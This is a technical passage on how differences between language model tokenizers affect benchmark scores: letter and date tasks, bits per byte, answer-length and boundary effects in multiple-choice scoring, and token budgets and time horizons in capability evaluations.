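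*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with questions in five languages, suggests that the effect in English is small. It tested 20 models without written reasoning. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.17 in English, −0.89 in Arabic and −0.97 in Hausa. As with Chiu's comparison across languages, training data could explain much of this. Some of the scores also look unreliable, since Qwen 3 14B averaged 16.8% while the much smaller Qwen 3 4B averaged 41.5%, which may reflect a problem with the answers' format. The study gives little reason to attribute a large gap between models on dates in English to the tokenizer.

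### How much of a general score is at stake?

A benchmark's overall score can only change through the items that depend on characters or dates. Their contribution to the gap between two models is easy to calculate:

contribution to the gap = share of such items × gap on those items

If 2% of a reasoning benchmark's items are of this kind and model A trails by 40 points on them, they account for 0.8 points of the overall gap. To explain a 5-point gap, they would have to make up at least 5% of the test, even if one model got all of them right and the other got none. The share differs between benchmarks, and may be close to 100% in a benchmark of word puzzles, so the evaluator has to count these items.

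Results from Rabe and colleagues also suggest a small effect on general tests. Adding spelling information more than doubled accuracy on letter counting but changed scores on most general benchmarks by less than 3 points. The score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 42.0% to 42.5%. The models scored about 1% on school mathematics problems, so they were too weak to test harder reasoning properly.

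Some test questions depend on characters without mentioning letters. In the re-segmentation experiments described earlier, Llama chose the right description of a piece of code more often when it received the code as single characters. A search for questions about spelling would miss them.

### What written reasoning changes

When a model spells out a token as "s, t, r, a, w", each letter is usually a separate token, and the model can count the letters as it writes. CharBench prevented this because it required models to answer with only a number, so its scores are a poor guide to how the same models would do in ordinary use.

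Better evidence on recent models comes from a preliminary check in a study of how shopping agents respond to persuasion. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each, with the providers' reasoning setting turned off and then set to high. Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%.

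| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Answers that spelled out the word, reasoning off | Median reasoning tokens, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% | 278 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% | 283.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | – |
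| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 23 points with reasoning off, but the two models tied with reasoning on. The gap may come from how the models answered rather than from their tokenizers. With reasoning off, the Claude models usually spelled the word out in their visible answers, while GPT-5.4 usually replied in one short sentence. Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't put models from different companies under the same conditions.

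"Strawberry" itself makes a poor test because the question is so well known that a model may have learned the answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 95 times out of 100 but never correctly counted the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy". With reasoning, it was right every time. Five questions are too few to rank the models, however often Halimeh and colleagues repeated them.

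Spelling out a word takes tokens. GPT-5.4 typically used 88 or 89 reasoning tokens to produce a one-number answer, and Gemini 3.5 Flash used about three times as many. Harder tasks take far more. In SyntaxBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B averaged 1,555 reasoning tokens on questions about how many edits turn one string into another, but scored only 37.5%.

Reasoning sometimes lowers scores. When given four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes with 95.2% accuracy without reasoning and 88.6% with it, although reasoning helped when there were no examples. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 85.0% on the same task, but nearly all its failures were responses with no usable answer (14.8% of all responses) rather than wrong answers. For Gemma 4 31B, Larni and colleagues found almost no difference between scores with and without reasoning on the easier tasks. They also recorded zero reasoning tokens for that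 model, so the reasoning setting may not have worked.

### Tagging items that depend on characters or dates

An evaluator can check how far such items affect a comparison without knowing exactly how each model handles letters.

1. Write the tagging rules before looking at any scores. Tag an item "characters" if its answer depends on how a string is written, as in anagrams, letter counts and code that edits text. Tag it "dates" if the model has to calculate, compare or convert dates. A history question that merely mentions 1789 doesn't count. A keyword search can find candidates, but two people should read them, along with a random sample of the remaining items, and report how often they agree.
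2. Run each available tokenizer on the tagged words and dates. Record the length of each string, its number of tokens and, for questions about a letter's position, the length of the token that contains the letter. Compare accuracy across token counts only among strings of the same length.
3. Test every model with reasoning off and on. Log the reasoning tokens to confirm that the setting worked, and note how often the visible answer spells out the word. Count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.
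4. Report each model's score on all items, on the tagged items and on the rest, and check whether the ranking changes.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, of which 30 carry a tag.

| Hypothetical scores | All 500 items | 30 tagged items | 470 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 77.0% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Model B | 79.0% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| A minus B | −2.0 | −50.0 | +1.1 |

The ranking reverses, but neither overall lead means much, because each has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the models' errors are independent. The 50-point gap on the tagged items is far larger than its standard error of about 11 points, so A has a real weakness on those items, which lowers its score on the full benchmark by 3 points.

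Leaving out the tagged items doesn't prove that the tokenizer caused the weakness. Model A may be bad at dates because it doesn't know the calendar. The evaluator can test this by repeating the tagged items with spaces between the letters and separators in the dates, then measuring how much the gap changes, as with the regrouped numbers earlier. Including some invented words also helps, as does making 1, 2 and 3 equally common as correct counts, so that a model can't do well by always answering 1.

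If model A catches up only when it writes out its reasoning, a company that sorts records by date with reasoning turned off should keep the tagged items in the score and weight them more heavily than the benchmark does.

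## Scoring answers when models use different tokens

The arithmetic and spelling tests mostly score the text a model writes. Many other benchmarks use the multiple-choice procedure described earlier, in which the harness picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Because a model assigns probabilities token by token, a score can depend on how many tokens an answer has and where their boundaries fall.

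### Perplexity and bits per byte

A model gives every token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The harness adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. The result is the model's loss on the text, in units called nats, and a lower loss means better prediction. Longer texts have larger losses, so evaluators divide by length. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the usual ways of doing this, including:

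perplexity per token = exp(loss ÷ number of tokens)

bits per byte = loss ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Dividing a value in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

The two measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose models A and B predict the same 1,000-byte text.

| Hypothetical model | Tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
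|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 2.0 | 500 | 7.4 | 0.72 |
| B | 200 | 2.4 | 480 | 11.0 | 0.69 |

A has the lower perplexity only because its tokenizer spreads the loss over more predictions. B gave the whole text a probability about 500 million times higher (e²⁰), so it ranks first on bits per byte.

Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found the same kind of reversal among released models, which it tested on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral's tokenizer needed 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's on that text. To correct for such differences, the paper divides every model's total loss by Llama 3's token count. This ranks models exactly as bits per byte does, since both divide total loss by a number that is the same for every model.

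| Model | Perplexity per own token | Perplexity per Llama 3 token |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.20 | 10.20 |

Mixtral ranks above Gemma before the correction and below Gemma after it, and Qwen and Llama also swap ranks. The corrected gap between Mixtral and Gemma is so small that a different text could easily reverse their order again.

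Bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. When a document is too long for a model, lm-evaluation-harness cuts it into separate windows of a fixed number of tokens. The opening of each window is hard to predict because the model has little earlier text to go on. A tokenizer that needs fewer tokens fits more text into each window, so its model has fewer openings to predict. Overlapping windows reduce the problem but require more compute.

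### Answers of different lengths

The highest total log-probability tends to go to a short answer, because every extra token lowers the total. Harnesses therefore offer scores adjusted for length:

score per token = ln P(answer | question) ÷ number of tokens in the answer

score per byte = ln P(answer | question) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can make two models choose different answers even when they assign the same probabilities. In a hypothetical question, both models give the right answer a log-probability of −6 and the wrong one −8. Their tokenizers differ only in how they split the wrong answer.

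| | Right answer (12 bytes) | Wrong answer (14 bytes) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, both models | −6 | −8 | right |
| Per byte, both models | −0.50 | −0.57 | right |
| Per token, model A | −3.0 (2 tokens) | −2.0 (4 tokens) | wrong |
| Per token, model B | −3.0 (2 tokens) | −4.0 (2 tokens) | right |

Dividing by bytes avoids this, and Altıntaş and colleagues scored TokSuite that way. But the tokenizer still affects the probabilities. With scores divided by bytes, the untrained models described earlier would always pick the answer with the fewest tokens per byte. Only dividing by tokens makes all the answers tie, as they should for a model that knows nothing. Trained models are far from this extreme, but weak ones are probably closer to it than strong ones.

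Another adjustment compares each answer's probability with and without the question:

score = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | no question)

If a tokenizer splits an answer awkwardly, the split is likely to penalize both terms, so much of the penalty cancels out. Biderman and colleagues call this method nonstandard, and it requires extra runs of the model. It is a useful check alongside the total and the score per byte when comparing models with different tokenizers. If the models' ranking depends on which of the three an evaluator uses, the benchmark doesn't support a firm ranking.

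Evaluators can avoid the length problem by labelling the answers A to D and comparing only the probabilities of the letters, but this changes the test. Biderman and colleagues scored several models both ways on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 56.7% with full answers to 81.3% with letters, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to guessing. A model may give the highest probability to the right answer text and still be unable to match it to its letter.

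### The space before an answer letter

Even a single letter can be two different tokens. Llama 3.1 has one vocabulary entry for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. The harness compares the plain letters if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, or the letters with a space in front if the prompt ends right after the colon. Researchers and popular evaluation tools use both conventions.

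One argument for scoring plain letters is that they are the same tokens that label the options in the question, so the model only has to repeat one. The argument for including the leading space is that the tokenizer produces a letter with its space when it receives "Answer: D" as a whole, so this choice matches the canonical segmentation.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 open-weight models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-Neo families. The main test was MMLU, with 14,042 questions. The others were ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA.

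On MMLU, all 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, enough to change which model came first.

| MMLU accuracy | Plain letter | Letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

Neither lead is large. If the models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about half a point, so the two models that trade first place are nearly tied. Differences as large as the paper's headline figure of 11% are also unusual. The largest was a gain of 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gain on HellaSwag, but its results table shows it on TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

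The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. For Llama 3.1 8B, it held in six languages, with worked examples in the prompt, and with the options in different orders. Shuffling the options moved that model's score by about one point, while changing how the space was tokenized moved it by about two. The space made no difference when the options were numbered, because Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. The tokenization of the space also affected how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the average mismatch fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points when the space was part of the letter's token.

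The paper recommends keeping the space with the letter and ranking models only on results obtained that way. This is sensible for these tokenizers because it gives each model the tokens it learned in training. An evaluator with a different tokenizer should first check that the harness compares the tokens that follow "Answer:" in ordinary text.

### Where the prompt ends

The space is one case of a general problem. A harness usually tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and joins the two lists of tokens, which forces a token boundary at the end of the prompt. If the tokenizer would have produced a token that crosses that point, the model receives a sequence that almost never appeared in its training data.

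Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin", with "g" as the continuation. Llama 3.2 1B's tokenizer has a single token for "processing", but because the prompt stops before the "g", the model receives "process" and "in" instead. It then gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" would have appeared as the single token, so "process" followed by "in" was evidence of a different word. Split this way, the whole phrase gets a probability about 30 million times lower than with its canonical segmentation.

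In English, evaluators can usually avoid this by ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a token boundary falls at the end of the prompt. Lm-evaluation-harness moves any trailing space from the prompt to the start of the answer for this reason. This works less well where there are no spaces between words. Xu and colleagues measured how often a boundary between words, or after a punctuation mark in code, falls inside a token.

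| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.1% | 5.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

These differences mean the problem could confound comparisons between models. The German figures are for the joins inside compound words, so a German test that asks models to complete compounds could penalize Llama 3 about ten times as often as Gemma.

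When the problem does occur, it is severe. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, testing only places where a word boundary fell inside a token. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 93.9% of the time when the supplied text stopped at the previous token boundary, but 15.4% when it stopped at the word boundary. In code, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 5.1%. Larger models in the same family lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned their tokenizer's patterns better. A stronger model may therefore be no more robust to this problem.

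For multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator can tokenize the prompt and each answer together and compare the probabilities of the complete strings. The prompt text is the same each time, so its probability doesn't affect which answer scores highest. For tests that require generation, some methods back up from the end of the prompt. Token healing removes the last token and makes the model rewrite its characters, which raised Qwen3-32B to 99.1% in Chinese but only 83.2% in German. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more thorough method, ByteSampler. It lists the canonical token sequences that begin with the prompt's text, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt, and samples among them by probability. Xu and colleagues found that it reached 100% in Chinese, German and code, with about one extra forward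 pass.

### Adding up every segmentation

Scoring a string in its canonical segmentation leaves out part of its probability. The probability of the text itself is the sum over all its segmentations, such as the four for "cans" in the earlier example:

P("cans") = P(cans) + P(can, s) + P(c, an, s) + P(c, a, n, s)

Kris Cao and Laura Rimell argued for this sum in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021), saying that it better represents what a model can do without the constraint of the tokenizer. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out a flaw, in principle, in canonical scores. Their total over all possible strings can be less than 1, because the model assigns the remaining probability to other segmentations. A model that assigns more probability to those segmentations looks slightly worse at predicting text than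 it is.

The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, proved that computing the exact sum over them is computationally hard. Hayase and colleagues estimated that, for strings of 100 characters, ordinary scoring processes about 24 tokens, while following every token sequence that covers the string would require processing about 2 × 10³⁰. ByteSampler needs less than one extra token on average, but only because it ignores non-canonical segmentations.

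Researchers therefore estimate the sum from a sample. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues drew 30 segmentations of each text, favouring those with a higher probability under the model, and weighted them to correct for this bias. For GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, using the sum usually improved bits per character by less than 0.5%. The largest improvement was 2%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. For about 90% of the words in Wikipedia articles, the sampling procedure chose the canonical segmentation with a probability above 99.9%. The exceptions were mostly long, rare words such as "temnospondyls".

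These estimates may be somewhat low. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) scored many distinct segmentations directly, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the non-canonical part of the sum. A sampling method related to Chirkova's gave estimates below that minimum in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and test. When they chose answers by the non-canonical part alone, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on ARC questions fell from 93.4% to 81.1%. Llama 2 improved by a few points on medical questions, but with 250 questions that could be chance.

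For most comparisons, the canonical score is good enough. In the example of models A and B, improving only A's score by 2% would lower it from 0.72 to 0.71 bits per byte, which is still worse than B's 0.69. The sum is worth estimating when two models are closer than that, or when the text has many rare words that at least one tokenizer splits.

### Bytes across languages

Bits per byte is a fair way to compare two models on the same text, since the byte count is identical for both, but it can mislead when comparing one model's English with its Chinese, since the same content can take a different number of bytes in each language. Suppose a model needs 100 bits to predict an English sentence and 100 bits to predict its Chinese translation. If the English takes 120 bytes and the Chinese 90, the model scores 0.83 bits per byte in English and 1.11 in Chinese, so it looks worse at Chinese although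 it predicted the same content equally well.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests this with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another, so every language had the same content. Bits per byte consistently ranked Chinese last. Across the languages, bits per byte had a correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes, so languages with longer texts tended to get better scores. Measuring per character has the same problem, because Chinese also uses fewer characters. Perplexity mostly followed the number of tokens, and smaller vocabularies scored better in every language.

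The paper recommends comparing the total loss on parallel sentences, without dividing by any unit of text. That total had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. Ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate correlation with bytes or characters, but the contrast with −0.94 is clear. For BLOOM, only the total loss ranked the four languages tested in order of their share of the training data. Bits per byte ranked Chinese last, although it had the second-largest share. Perplexity ranked Russian first despite its very small share, because BLOOM's tokenizer breaks Russian into many small, predictable pieces.

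This method needs enough good translations. In a comparison of English and German, the ranking became stable only at about 500 sentences. A language may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model, and the total loss would include that difficulty. An evaluator comparing two models across many languages should therefore report the result for each language separately. Averaging bits per byte would give more weight to languages with compact scripts.

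### Tests that read written answers

Probability scoring remains useful for base models, which often can't give a usable written answer. It also gives smoother measurements for small models, so controlled tokenizer experiments such as TokSuite rely on it. Biderman and colleagues note that many providers of commercial models withhold token probabilities or restrict access to them, which forces evaluators to score generated text instead. The arithmetic tests of GPT-5 and Claude described earlier do this, as do coding tests that run the model's program to see whether it works.

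Most of the problems in this section disappear when a model writes its own answer. The model generates the answer's tokens itself, the scores need no adjustment for option length, and in a chat format control tokens separate the prompt from the reply. Written reasoning reduces the problems even when the harness compares letter probabilities at the end. In *Mind the Gap*, when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, the gain from tokenizing the space together with the answer letter fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

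Scoring generated text can also introduce errors through the program that extracts the answer. A rule written for one model's style can miss correct answers from another, so Biderman and colleagues urge evaluators to publish both the extraction code and the models' outputs. The boundary problem can also return if the harness writes the start of the model's reply. Starting the reply with "Answer:" and a trailing space, or with half a line of code, forces a token boundary just as a badly chosen prompt does.

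## Giving models equal token budgets

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, mostly to control costs, and usually give every model the same cap, or token budget. A model that writes its own answer can reach the cap before it finishes. Equal token budgets do not give models equal amounts of text, computation or money. The difference in text is modest for most leading models working in English or code, but it became harder to ignore in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a tokenizer that can produce about 40% more tokens for the same English text.

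### What an equal limit leaves unequal

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) points out that people often treat the token as a stable unit, although its length varies with the model and the kind of text. In *Token-as-a-Utility*, Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) ran 16 tokenizers on the same English sentences, and the highest token count was 1.22 times the lowest. For code, token counts from ten tokenizers differed by a factor of 1.09 to 1.21, depending on the programming language.

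The number of bytes per token can depend more on the kind of text than on the tokenizer. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found between 2.4 and 5.5 bytes per token in different documents, while the medians for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 tokenizers differed by only 3% on books and 5% on scientific texts. A limit of a million tokens therefore allows much less text on some tasks than on others. This variation doesn't bias a comparison in which both models do the same tasks, but a difference between their tokenizers can bias it.

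The computation behind a token depends mainly on the size of the model. Aun and colleagues give a formula for reading a prompt, which in simplified form is:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens + attention term

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Leaving attention aside, a model with 100 billion active parameters does ten times as much computation per token as one with 10 billion. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens lowers the computation per byte, as Schaeffer and Koyejo note. Attention computation grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length in tokens. If a tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, the computation from active parameters rises by 35% and attention computation by about 82%.

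Computing cost also depends on how many requests the hardware serves at once. Aun and colleagues calculate that, for one model on one graphics card, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when the card serves one request as when it serves 70 together. This is because the card has to read the model's weights from memory once per step, however many requests share that step.

Models also differ in price per token. At the list prices that Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) used in *APEX-Accounting*, a test of bookkeeping tasks, one dollar bought about 71,000 tokens from Claude Fable 5 and 645,000 from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

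### The Claude tokenizer change

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said the same input would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) measured the change on four documents with Anthropic's token counts.

| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 ÷ Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
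| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
| The same, Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,366 | 3,360 | 1.01 |
| A long Python file | 44,014 | 56,118 | 56,113 | 1.27 |

The English ratio is above Anthropic's range. At a fixed token limit, a model with the new tokenizer can handle about 30% less English text and 22% less Python, but almost as much Mandarin. A single correction factor for Claude would therefore be wrong for most tests.

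Sonnet 5's token counts are five or six below Opus 4.7's for every document, regardless of length. The gap probably comes from fixed text around each message, so the two models appear to share a tokenizer. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 seem to use it too, since a prompt that is 6,614 tokens for Opus 4.6 is 9,619 for both of them. Evaluators can compare counts in the same way for later models, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

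More tokens for the same text doesn't always mean more tokens for the same task, because a newer model may need to write less. Reports on Opus 4.7 point in different directions:

- Anthropic found that token use improved at every effort level on an internal coding test, although the model thinks more at higher effort levels, particularly late in long tasks.
- Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, a test of 200 mathematics, coding and science problems, found that average output fell from 28,582 tokens with Opus 4.6 to 7,481 with Opus 4.7. Accuracy was about the same, at 84.5% and 83.0%.
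- According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices.

The kind of work measured may explain part of the disagreement. OckBench counts only output tokens, and a model can offset a less compact tokenizer by writing less. It cannot shorten the files and tool results it must read, and agents read far more than they write. OckBench also lists no effort setting for either Claude model, so different settings could explain some of the drop. Anthropic recommends measuring the difference on one's own traffic, and the same advice applies to evaluators' tasks.

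### Token budgets and time horizons at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the clearest evidence on how token budgets affect results, much of it about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and tasks that involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses in self-contained systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

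AISI chose this low limit to keep results comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. The limit is therefore part of what makes the test hard, so tokenizer differences are more likely to affect results than they would be under a limit that models rarely reach.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how much the token limit matters. For current frontier models, the time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is very approximate because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI description. About 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer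 models gained more from the extra tokens. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, gives the fullest account of the method. Its budgets count the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens together. Neither the paper nor AISI's two articles adjusts for tokenizer differences. This probably has little effect on the paper's main comparison of model generations, which covers Claude models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, because the Claude models all predate Claude's new tokenizer and OpenAI has used the same tokenizer since GPT-4o.

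But the paper also recommends comparing model generations "at matched budgets". If a developer changes its tokenizer between generations, the same number of tokens no longer covers the same amount of text. Many published results can't be compared even token for token. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% stated no token limit and 93% stated no cost limit.

### An illustration: how far could a horizon move?

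This calculation is an illustration, not a measured effect. Suppose a model's horizon grows as a power *k* of its budget. AISI's two frontier figures then give:

*k* = ln(14 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 0.65

If a new tokenizer makes the same work take *r* times as many tokens, the model behaves as if its budget were *r* times smaller, and its horizon shrinks by a factor of *r*^0.65.

| Tokens for the same work | Equivalent old budget | Horizon | Change |
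|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 times | 2.50 million | 2.00 hours | – |
| 1.10 times | 2.27 million | 1.88 hours | −6% |
| 1.35 times | 1.85 million | 1.65 hours | −18% |
| 1.42 times | 1.76 million | 1.59 hours | −20% |

The exponent is uncertain. AISI reports that one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same two budgets, which gives an exponent of 0.60 and a loss of 16% at a ratio of 1.35. Another AISI finding allows for a larger loss. Across its cyber tasks and the software tasks of METR, a non-profit evaluator, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task grew as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, horizons would grow as budget to the power 1.0 to 1.4, and a ratio of 1.35 would cut them by 26% to 35%. Models also fail for other reasons, so the true loss is probably smaller. If the new model does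 the same work with less text, it might lose nothing.

In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that rate, an 18% loss equals about 1.3 months of progress, and a 6% loss equals less than two weeks.

A shift in a single model's time horizon from 2 hours to 1.65 would be hard to detect, because the published uncertainty is probably larger. AISI resampled its tasks and runs 1,000 times to draw 95% bands around each horizon. It shows the bands on a chart without listing their values. It describes the upper bounds for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as large because both models solved nearly all the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the suite are expert estimates rather than measurements.

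A trend in time horizons is more sensitive to a tokenizer change than a single horizon is. Suppose horizons double every 4.7 months for a year, but the last model has a new tokenizer that lowers its horizon by 18%. A line from the first model to the last would give a doubling time of 5.3 months. By comparison, AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out of its data. If every later model kept the new tokenizer, horizons would stay lower, but the growth rate would recover.

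An 18% shift could change a safety decision only if the horizon is already close to the level that triggers it.

### Evidence that the effect is usually small

Du and colleagues tested whether tokenizers could explain the differences in length they found. They took one model's complete answers to the OckBench problems, including its reasoning, and counted the tokens with the tokenizers of several mainstream models. The totals varied by at most 10%. Du and colleagues don't name the tokenizers, so the figure may not cover Claude's new one, but it agrees with the similar English counts given earlier for leading tokenizers.

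Output length varied far more. DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum setting averaged 83,585 output tokens per problem, about 26 times as many as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, with nearly the same accuracy. GPT-5.5 used 2.8 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at medium, with the same tokenizer. If one model exhausts its budget long before another, an evaluator should therefore first check the effort settings and how much each model tends to write.

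A smaller effective budget also costs little where extra tokens add little. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose between a typical published budget and a much larger one. If scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in tokens, the loss from a less compact tokenizer is roughly:

points lost = points gained per tenfold increase × log₁₀ *r*

For a ratio of 1.35, the logarithm is 0.13. The last column below applies this formula to their results.

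| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Average gain | Estimated loss at a ratio of 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 points | 1.5 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 points | 0.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
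| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 points | under 0.1 points |

These losses are small compared with the run-to-run variation common in agent tests. But they are averages, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. A model whose score is still rising steeply when the budget runs out would lose more.

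The share of runs that exhaust the token budget is a quick way to tell whether the budget matters. If almost none do, differences in tokens per byte can't change the score much through the budget. When models received no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs exhausted the budget, compared with 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. Most of the other runs stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer.

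### Context limits and compaction

Other limits besides the total budget are also stated in tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a context window of a million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 for Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. If a new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens as the old one for the same text, a window of that size holds about 26% less text, and a document that just fitted before may need cutting. McFadyen and colleagues also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call, and such a limit could cut one model's reasoning short before another's.

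In an agent test, the scaffold usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a budget that includes input tokens may count the same text many times. In a hypothetical test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first step uses 2,000 tokens, the second uses 4,000, and the model can complete 49 steps before the budget runs out. If a new tokenizer turns the same text into 2,700 tokens per step, the model can complete 42 steps, which is 14% fewer. The reduction would be 26% if the scaffold counted each piece of text only once.

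Longer tests often use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary written by the model. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, compaction happened whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Once compaction starts, both models' conversations stay below the same number of tokens, so each step uses about the same number of tokens and both models get a similar number of steps. But the model with the less compact tokenizer reaches the threshold after less text, so it has to summarize more often, and each summary may lose a detail it needs later, such as a password or a failed attempt.

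An evaluator can make the amount of retained text more equal by raising the compaction trigger for the model that uses more tokens for the same text, as long as its context window has room. If it uses 1.35 times as many tokens, the trigger would rise from 130,000 to about 175,000. For a test of models as sold, it is better to use the products' own compaction rules.

### Choosing the unit

The right unit for the budget depends on which of the claims described earlier the comparison is meant to support.

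| Unit | Suits a claim about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | versions of a model that share a tokenizer, or products with token limits | covers different amounts of text when tokenizers differ |
| Bytes of text | ability, when both models should have equal room to read and write | evaluators can't measure reasoning text that the provider hides |
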